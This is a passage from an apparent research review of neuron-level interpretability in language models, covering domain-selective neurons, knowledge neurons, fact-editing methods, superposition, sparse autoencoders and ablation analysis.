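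GPT-2 is a useful control for the texts themselves, but not for everything a successful model does with them. It usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair, so it barely responded to the difference that attribution patching relies on. A capable model does respond to that difference, and its neurons might then group by the form of the answer rather than the reasoning behind it, which a GPT-2 control couldn't detect. An untrained or partly trained copy of one of the six models would be a closer comparison, since GPT-2 differs from them in size and training data as well as ability.

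The researchers also tried to recover the domains from the wording of the tasks' prompts alone. They measured the prompts' similarity in four ways and ran the same clustering algorithm on each set of results. SBERT, a model trained to detect whether sentences have similar meanings, gave the best match with the four domains. Its adjusted Rand index was 0.39, half the index from clustering by neurons. Simple word counts gave 0.12.

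They then estimated how much more two tasks overlap when they belong to the same domain, after accounting for the similarity of their prompts. The difference was between 0.38 and 0.47 standard deviations with the three cruder measures of similarity. With SBERT it was only 0.14, though still statistically significant. SBERT measures meaning better than the other three and removed more of the effect, so an even better measure might remove more.

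None of these measures captures the structure of the prompts, which could matter most for physical reasoning. Seven of its nine tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a new case. In one task, the examples are labelled "absorbs" and "reflects", and the model must choose the right label for a torch shining on charcoal or on a steel knife. Neurons that match a new case to one of two labelled examples would activate differently on the two prompts, so they could score highly on all seven tasks even if they have nothing to do with physics.

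Three social tasks also use two worked examples. If the template matters, these three should share more neurons with the physical tasks than the other six social tasks do. Han and colleagues could check this with their existing data.

### Why academic subjects look different

Armstrong and colleagues found no neuron with more than 60% of its activity in one academic subject area. The apparent conflict with the MIT result from Han and colleagues may arise because the two studies use "domain" differently. Armstrong and colleagues divide questions by subject matter, so their "quantitative reasoning" category includes physics as well as algebra and formal logic. Han and colleagues divide tasks by mental operation, such as calculating or working out what someone feels. A model could have neurons for calculation without having any for biology.

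Some results fit both ways of dividing tasks. Removing code neurons made all three of Armstrong and colleagues' models worse at mathematics, and code and arithmetic also group together in the MIT study. The neurons for the three legal benchmarks discussed earlier overlap too, but those benchmarks share a format as well as a subject.

The studies also measure different things. Suppose a neuron has a magnitude of 1 on almost every token in four domains, but on the last token of a 50-token arithmetic problem, its magnitude is 3 for one answer and 1 for the other. If both answers are equally common, its average for arithmetic is 1.02 and its share of activity there is 0.254, close to the 0.25 of a neuron with no preference. Attribution patching would record a difference of 2 and could rank the neuron near the top if the output is sensitive to it. The neuron would therefore look unselective in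 one study but could look important for formal reasoning in the other.

The number of neurons selected also matters. Armstrong and colleagues zeroed at least 0.5% of a model's neurons, five times the main cut-off in the MIT study. With 2% zeroed, the damage within a subject was up to 2.4 times the damage to other subjects. In the MIT study, the ratio for mental operations in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 4.7 with 1% of neurons to 2.6 with 5%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the MIT researchers tested the neurons on different tasks from those used to select them and used a more disruptive replacement. Still, the ratios are much closer than the descriptions "no selective neurons" and "modular architecture" suggest.

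Model size is a less convincing explanation, because grouping didn't increase consistently with size within the MIT study. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap was 3.5 in the 24-billion-parameter model, 5.9 in one of the two 32-billion-parameter models and 4.3 in the largest. A change could still occur between 7 billion parameters, the size of the largest model tested on academic subjects, and 24 billion, the size of the smallest tested on mental operations.

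The researchers also explain the separate neurons differently. Armstrong and colleagues argue that separate groups form when training texts use different tokens. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons stop different kinds of reasoning from interfering with one another. Physical and social reasoning both use everyday English and are less clearly separated from other domains than formal reasoning is, which fits the token explanation. But the language tasks also use ordinary English words, and their neurons are the most selective, so tokens alone probably don't explain the results.

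To decide between these explanations, researchers could vary the subject and the mental operation independently. For example, they could write arithmetic, grammar and emotion questions about medicine, law and sport, each with several templates and answer formats. A question about the total of three drug doses would involve the same operation as a question about the total of three fines, and the same subject as a question about how a patient feels. They would apply both scores to the same questions, using small and large models from one family.

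If attribution grouped the questions by operation but average activity showed no neurons selective for operations or subjects, the choice of score would explain most of the conflict. If both scores showed neurons selective for operations but not for subjects, the meaning of "domain" would explain it. Model size would be a likely explanation if the questions grouped by operation only in the larger models. If the grouping disappeared when the template or answer format changed, the original domains would have come largely from the prompts.

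## Whether knowledge sits in few neurons or many

Researchers who say that a model's knowledge sits in a small number of neurons can mean three different things:

- Few neurons are active at once.
- Removing few neurons is enough to damage an ability.
- Few neurons store a given fact.

There is good evidence for the first two in some models, but neither implies the third. Disabling three neurons wrecked nearly everything Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could do, but three neurons can't contain everything it had learned. Cutting the wire between a radio and its battery likewise silences every station, although the wire contains none of the programmes. A super weight is a single number, so it can't contain everything a model has learned either.

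A fact can be spread across many neurons in a layer even if only a few are active on any one prompt. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and each prompt activates 100 of them. If ten ways of asking for the capital of Ireland activate ten non-overlapping sets of 100, the layer uses all 1,000 neurons for this one fact.

### How many neurons are active at once

*SGA-Sparse* (2026) defines a layer's sparsity as 1 − *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of neurons in the layer and *k* is the number that stay in use. With ReLU, one can measure this by counting the neurons that output zero. By this measure, Geva and colleagues' small model had a sparsity of 50% to 90% on a typical input.

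Gated models rarely produce exact zeros. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports no sparsity after SiLU in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning with ReLU produced about 80% zeros, but the model wasn't competitive until the researchers added stochastic activations.

For gated models, it makes more sense to ask how many activations can be set to zero without harming the model. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept the smallest set of activations in each layer that made up at least a fraction *p* of the layer's total magnitude. If five neurons have magnitudes of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and *p* is 0.8, the rule keeps the first two and sets the other three to zero, for a sparsity of 60%. The researchers tested a range of values for *p* on nine benchmarks. They defined a model's *critical sparsity*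 as the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

The table gives their results for the product of the two branches. The last column is the number of neurons in the model multiplied by the share that has to stay.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Critical sparsity | Neurons still needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 131,072 | 44.4% | 73,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 179,712 | 50.2% | 89,000 |
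| Llama 3.1-8B | 458,752 | 51.9% | 221,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,333,248 | 74.1% | 345,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,769,472 | 65.7% | 608,000 |

Larger models can usually do without a larger share of their activations, although Qwen2.5-14B could do without 71.7%, more than Qwen2.5-32B could. However, larger models still need more neurons in total. Gemma 3 27B needs a smaller share of its neurons than the 1B version but nearly four times as many. The instruction-tuned 27B model has a critical sparsity of 84.1%, which leaves about 213,000 neurons.

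Szatkowski and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound, because a rule tailored to each layer might remove more. Critical sparsity also varied considerably between benchmarks.

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse by design. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token to 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, so at most 6.25% of the layer's neurons process it. Researchers found that the chosen experts are themselves about as sparse as ordinary models. If half of their neurons are dispensable, about 3% of the layer's neurons are enough to process a token.

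The neurons a model uses also change as it generates text. Szatkowski and colleagues studied LLaDA-8B, which generates text by refining the whole of it over many steps instead of adding one token at a time. The overlap between the neurons it needed at the first step and those it needed at later steps fell quickly. So a model that uses few neurons at each step can still use many over a whole task.

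### Knowledge neurons

The best-known version of the third claim comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). Dai, Dong and colleagues studied BERT-base, a model that fills in missing words and has 36,864 feed-forward neurons. They gave it *cloze prompts*, sentences with a blank for the answer, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". The prompts covered 27,738 facts and 34 relations, such as place of birth, with an average of 8.6 wordings per relation.

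For each prompt, the researchers used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the correct answer. They kept every neuron whose score was more than a fifth of the highest. Some of these neurons might respond to grammar or to particular words, so the researchers kept only those that met this threshold for more than 70% of a fact's wordings.

This left an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact. The number is small because the researchers adjusted the 70% requirement for each relation until the average was between two and five.

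Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect. Suppressing them lowered the probability by 1.5%, and amplifying them lowered it by 1.3%. These changes are relative, so setting the knowledge neurons to zero would reduce a probability of 60% to about 43%, and the answer could still be the model's first choice. The knowledge neurons clearly influence the answer, but suppressing them removes less than a third of its probability on average.

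Dai and colleagues also measured the neurons' activation on sentences collected from the web. The average was 0.485 when the sentence contained both parts of the fact and a blank replaced the answer. It was 0.019 when the sentence only had to contain the subject and the blank replaced a random word. The two kinds of sentence differ both in whether they must contain both parts of the fact and in whether the model has to predict the answer. A neuron that promotes the word "Dublin" in any context would therefore also be more active on the first kind.

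The individual examples are more convincing. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland were strongly active on sentences that described it as the capital, and barely active on one that only recommended visiting the city.

An early LessWrong discussion, *knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers*, contrasted these results with Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that a BERT unit can seem to have a different meaning in each collection of text. It suggested that knowledge neurons might be exceptions that keep the same meaning across collections. The web sentences are some evidence for this, since the researchers had selected the neurons using other prompts.

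### Editing a fact through its neurons

Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts. To change an answer from *t* to *t*′, they altered the output vector of each of the fact's knowledge neurons:

$$w^{\text{out}}_i \leftarrow w^{\text{out}}_i - \mathbf{e}_t + 8\,\mathbf{e}_{t'}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_t$ and $\mathbf{e}_{t'}$ are the model's vectors for the old and new words. The researchers first left out neurons shared by at least 10% of the facts with the same relation, to avoid changing those facts too. The new answer became the model's first choice for 34.4% of facts, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

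This is weaker evidence of storage than it looks. The edit adds the new word directly to the neuron's output vector, so any neuron that is active on the prompt will promote that word, whatever the neuron did before. Editing random neurons may fail just because they are barely active on the prompt. Editing other neurons with equally strong activations would have been a fairer control.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to erase whole relations by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. For place of birth, perplexity rose by 107% on prompts about that relation and by 1% on others. For work location, the increases were 141% and 10%. Twenty neurons can therefore have a fairly specific effect on a relation, although higher perplexity doesn't mean the model has lost every fact of that type.

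Facts must share neurons, even though each fact is assigned only a few. An average of 4.13 neurons for each of 27,738 facts gives about 114,600 assignments, but BERT has only 36,864 neurons. Even if all of them were knowledge neurons, each would have to serve about three facts on average.

### Knowledge or patterns of expression

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, they found one neuron associated with the singular words "this" and "that" and another with the plural words "these" and "those". The plural neuron appeared for every combination of a plural determiner and noun they tested.

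Grammar was about as easy to locate as facts. The method kept only neurons that appeared in a set share of prompts. To leave two to five neurons, that share had to be 62–78% for six tests of grammar and 52–81% for six types of fact. Both kinds of neuron were mostly in the top layers.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made words such as "both" and "several" less likely, as one would expect of a neuron for grammatical number. But it also made "scattered" less likely, which can modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

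The intervention also rarely changed the model's choice between the two sentences. On the grammar test it affected most, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. The paper cites earlier tests of fact editing, which succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues therefore argue that feed-forward layers contain "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

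They make a similar argument about ROME, a method that edits a whole feed-forward matrix instead of a few neurons. ROME usually succeeds on the exact statement it targets. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to the original prompt, but it still called Ottawa the capital of Canada when the prompt began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

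After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still described Rome as the capital of Italy. Niu and colleagues count this as a failure, but the edit doesn't make that statement false, so this example is weaker evidence than their others.

These results show that the edits change something narrower than a fact, but feed-forward layers may still contain facts. A model could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is Canada's capital" as separate associations, so an edit could change one without changing the other. Whether these two associations count as knowledge depends partly on the definition, but a search with one type of prompt would miss some of the neurons that model uses for each fact.

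### Different wordings, different neurons

Dai and colleagues assumed that a fact's true knowledge neurons would appear for most of its wordings, and discarded the rest. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption by finding the neurons for each wording separately in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They then measured consistency:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{neurons that appear for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons that appear for any wording}}$$

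Suppose three wordings give the sets {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {F, G}. Seven different neurons appear, but only A appears in more than one set, so the score is 1/7, or about 0.14.

The researchers repeated the analysis with three methods of locating neurons and labelled facts with low overlap scores "inconsistent". All three methods agreed on this label for 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. These percentages depend on the cutoff the researchers chose, but overlap was low both above and below it. In Llama 3 8B, the average score was 0.03 for inconsistent facts and only 0.16 to 0.19 for "consistent" ones.

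Low overlap could just mean the methods are unreliable, so the researchers also tried to erase facts from Llama 3 8B. They set the weights of the neurons found for one wording of a fact to zero, then tested both that wording and the others. For consistent facts, the erasure score was 0.28 on the original wording and 0.30 on the others. For inconsistent facts, it was 0.34 on the original but only 0.04 on the others.

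Erasing the neurons for all the wordings at once raised the second score for inconsistent facts to 0.40. But it also more than doubled perplexity on Wikipedia text and lowered the score for leaving unrelated facts alone from 0.90 to 0.50. The combined set was evidently too large, or too important for other things, to count as a store for one fact.

In response, Chen, Cao and colleagues keep the original idea's role for small sets of neurons but drop its claim that a fact has one fixed set. They propose that neurons belong to a *query*, a particular way of asking for a fact, and that attention helps select the neurons for each query. An editing method based on this idea improved erasure in Llama 3 8B by 8% and 9% over two alternatives.

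### Where editing works

Another objection concerns the link between finding a fact and changing it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the researchers located 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by *causal tracing*. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

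$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{noised}}}$$

In one example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring some layers brought it back to 46.2%, the effect would be 0.5.

The researchers then used ROME to edit each fact at several layers. If an edit works by overwriting stored information, it should work best where tracing finds the fact. But at layer 6, the usual place for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

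Part of the reason is that ROME hardly ever failed. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. The high success rate also makes it hard to prove storage by editing, because if one can insert a new answer at almost any layer, success at a particular layer is weak evidence that the old answer was stored there.

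Hase and colleagues also tried other versions of the task. Tracing was more informative when the edit had to restore the correct answer to a noised prompt, but choosing an early or middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results.

The study tested layers, so it doesn't directly refute claims about individual neurons. Overriding a fact also differs from removing it, because someone can override a fact without knowing how the model stored it. Niu and colleagues accept the tracing results but reject the suggestion that understanding a model's mechanism better may not help to change its behaviour. They blame the narrow focus on feed-forward weights and recommend studying the whole path to an answer, including attention.

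### Neurons for relations and longer questions

Some of the neurons found for a fact may represent only its relation. In Dai and colleagues' study, two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 knowledge neurons, about 30% of the number typically found for one fact. Two facts with different relations shared an average of only 0.09. A neuron found for "The capital of Ireland is Dublin" could therefore contribute to answering any question about capitals.

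*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for neurons specific to a relation. The researchers switched off candidate neurons for one relation and tested the model on facts with that relation and with others. The more of a relation's neurons they switched off, the more of its facts the model got wrong. If a single neuron identified the relation, removing it would probably affect most of the relation's facts at once. The gradual loss suggests that different facts depend on the relation's neurons to different degrees.

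Some neurons served several relations, including some with little obvious connection to each other, and some worked across languages. Switching off one relation's neurons could improve the model's answers about another, perhaps because those neurons sometimes promote a competing answer.

Chen and colleagues extended the search beyond single-word answers. The query-relevant neurons they found mainly affected one school subject or language. The subject neurons were concentrated in Llama's middle layers and the language neurons were spread over different layers, whereas Dai and colleagues had found most of BERT's knowledge neurons near the top.

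A set that mainly affects biology questions could help with biological vocabulary or with recalling any biological fact. It needn't contain the facts themselves.

### Superposition

The rival picture is superposition, in which each neuron helps to represent many features. Suppose a tiny layer has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and has to represent three features:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
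|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| chess | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| tax law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Later layers can detect a feature by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row, adding the results, and replacing any negative total with zero. On French text, the French detector gives 1 and the others give 0. The chess and tax law detectors work the same way on their own text, so two neurons can represent three features without error if only one feature is present at a time.

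On a French text about chess, the two neurons' activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, so the French and chess detectors both give 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. Sparse activity, at least of features, thus makes it easier to spread information over many neurons, so the first claim can support the opposite of the third.

Larger layers have room for many more features. In a layer with 14,336 neurons, the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.008 in magnitude, so the layer can contain far more than 14,336 features that barely interfere with one another.

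In this example, removing neuron 2 leaves the French detector working, but chess and tax law then both produce an activation of −0.5, so the model can't distinguish them. A researcher might conclude that neuron 2 stores both chess and tax law, although neuron 1 also helped to represent them.

*Sparse probing* tests how many neurons a feature is spread across. A researcher trains a classifier to detect the feature from a small number of neurons, then sees how accuracy improves as the number grows. At one extreme, a single skill neuron is nearly enough to detect sentiment, whereas the probe for academic subjects combined weak signals from many neurons. Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

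### Features found by autoencoders

If features don't match neurons, a natural step is to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector *x* from the model and computes a longer list of feature values:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

A second matrix turns the list back into an approximation of *x*. Training adjusts the weights and the constants *b* to keep the approximation close while making most feature values zero. In the example above, an ideal autoencoder would turn the two neurons' activations into three features, one each for French, chess and tax law.

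Arora and colleagues list several problems with this approach. The autoencoder's approximation leaves an error that nobody has interpreted. One feature can split into several narrower ones, and a narrow feature can absorb some of the cases that a broader one should cover. Researchers also have to train the autoencoder separately, and retrain it to follow a model as it learns.

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons involving neurons were unfair because they used the vector that the feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, after the output matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations instead made the groups of units needed for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1-8B about 100 times smaller.

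To test such a group, called a *circuit*, they let the circuit's neurons respond to the text and fixed all other neurons at their average activations. They then measured *m*, the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verb forms:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}$$

"None" means every neuron is fixed at its average. If the difference is 4 for the whole model, 0 with no free neurons and 3.8 with only the circuit free, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit and freeing everything else. The result should be close to 0. If it isn't, the circuit has left out neurons that could do the same job.

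About 200 neurons chosen with relevance patching were enough to come close to ideal results on both tests, and autoencoder features did no better. Neurons chosen with integrated gradients had still been slightly behind autoencoder features, so part of the autoencoders' apparent advantage came from the selection method.

Neurons outside the circuit still add their average outputs, and attention can still respond to the text. So about 200 neurons carry nearly all the feed-forward information that depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, but the model may still rely on many others for a constant contribution.

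### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a two-step question in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 influential neurons for this question, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups.

Multiplying the activations in a group by a suitable factor changed the model's answer for five of the six groups. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. Changing the activation of a single neuron also made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of a set of 50 such questions.

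This is strong evidence that single neurons can have an understandable influence, and it doesn't depend on an autoencoder. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and the factor for each group to suit the demonstration. The descriptions also fit the groups imperfectly. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", though both contribute to the answer.

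Small circuits are compatible with superposition, because a behaviour can depend on only a few neurons while each of those neurons also serves other behaviours. If every behaviour needed 200 neurons of its own, Llama 3.1-8B would have room for only about 2,300 behaviours, far fewer than the facts it can recall. The model therefore has to reuse neurons across behaviours.

### What ablation curves should look like

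Removing more and more neurons should have different effects in a concentrated model and a distributed one. Suppose a rival answer scores 5, and the model gives the correct answer as long as the correct answer scores higher. In the concentrated model, ten neurons each add 1 to the correct answer's score, while in the distributed model, 1,000 neurons each add 0.01.

| Neurons removed | Score in the concentrated model | Score in the distributed model |
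|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 9.94 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.90 |
| 501 | 0 | 4.99 |

The concentrated model fails after losing six neurons and the distributed one after losing about 500. The score of the correct answer shows the difference from the start, but accuracy on this question shows only a sudden failure in both models. Researchers should therefore plot that score, or the answer's probability, as well as accuracy.

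The curves for *other* abilities matter just as much:

| How the model works | Target ability as neurons are removed | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| dedicated neurons | steep loss, then little change | almost unaffected |
| superposition | gradual loss | gradual loss, including in unrelated abilities |
| a shared bottleneck | sudden collapse | collapse at the same point |
| redundant dedicated neurons | little change, then sudden loss | almost unaffected |

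The language curves come closest to what dedicated neurons would produce, because disabling the highest-ranked neurons caused most of the damage and barely affected other languages. But even the top 0.5% of Mistral 7B's neurons is about 2,300, so the ability depends on a small share of the model's neurons but on more than just a few. The keystone and critical neurons look more like a shared bottleneck. For facts in Llama 3 8B, the result of trying to erase every wording looks more like superposition, because the model also got worse on unrelated text.

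Even an ablation curve that perfectly matched the pattern expected of dedicated neurons wouldn't show whether those neurons store the facts or only provide access to them. Retraining could help distinguish the two. A researcher could remove the neurons for a set of facts, briefly retrain the model on half of those facts, and test it on the other half. If the model also recovered the half it wasn't retrained on, it must have kept those facts elsewhere, and the ablation had only cut off access to them.
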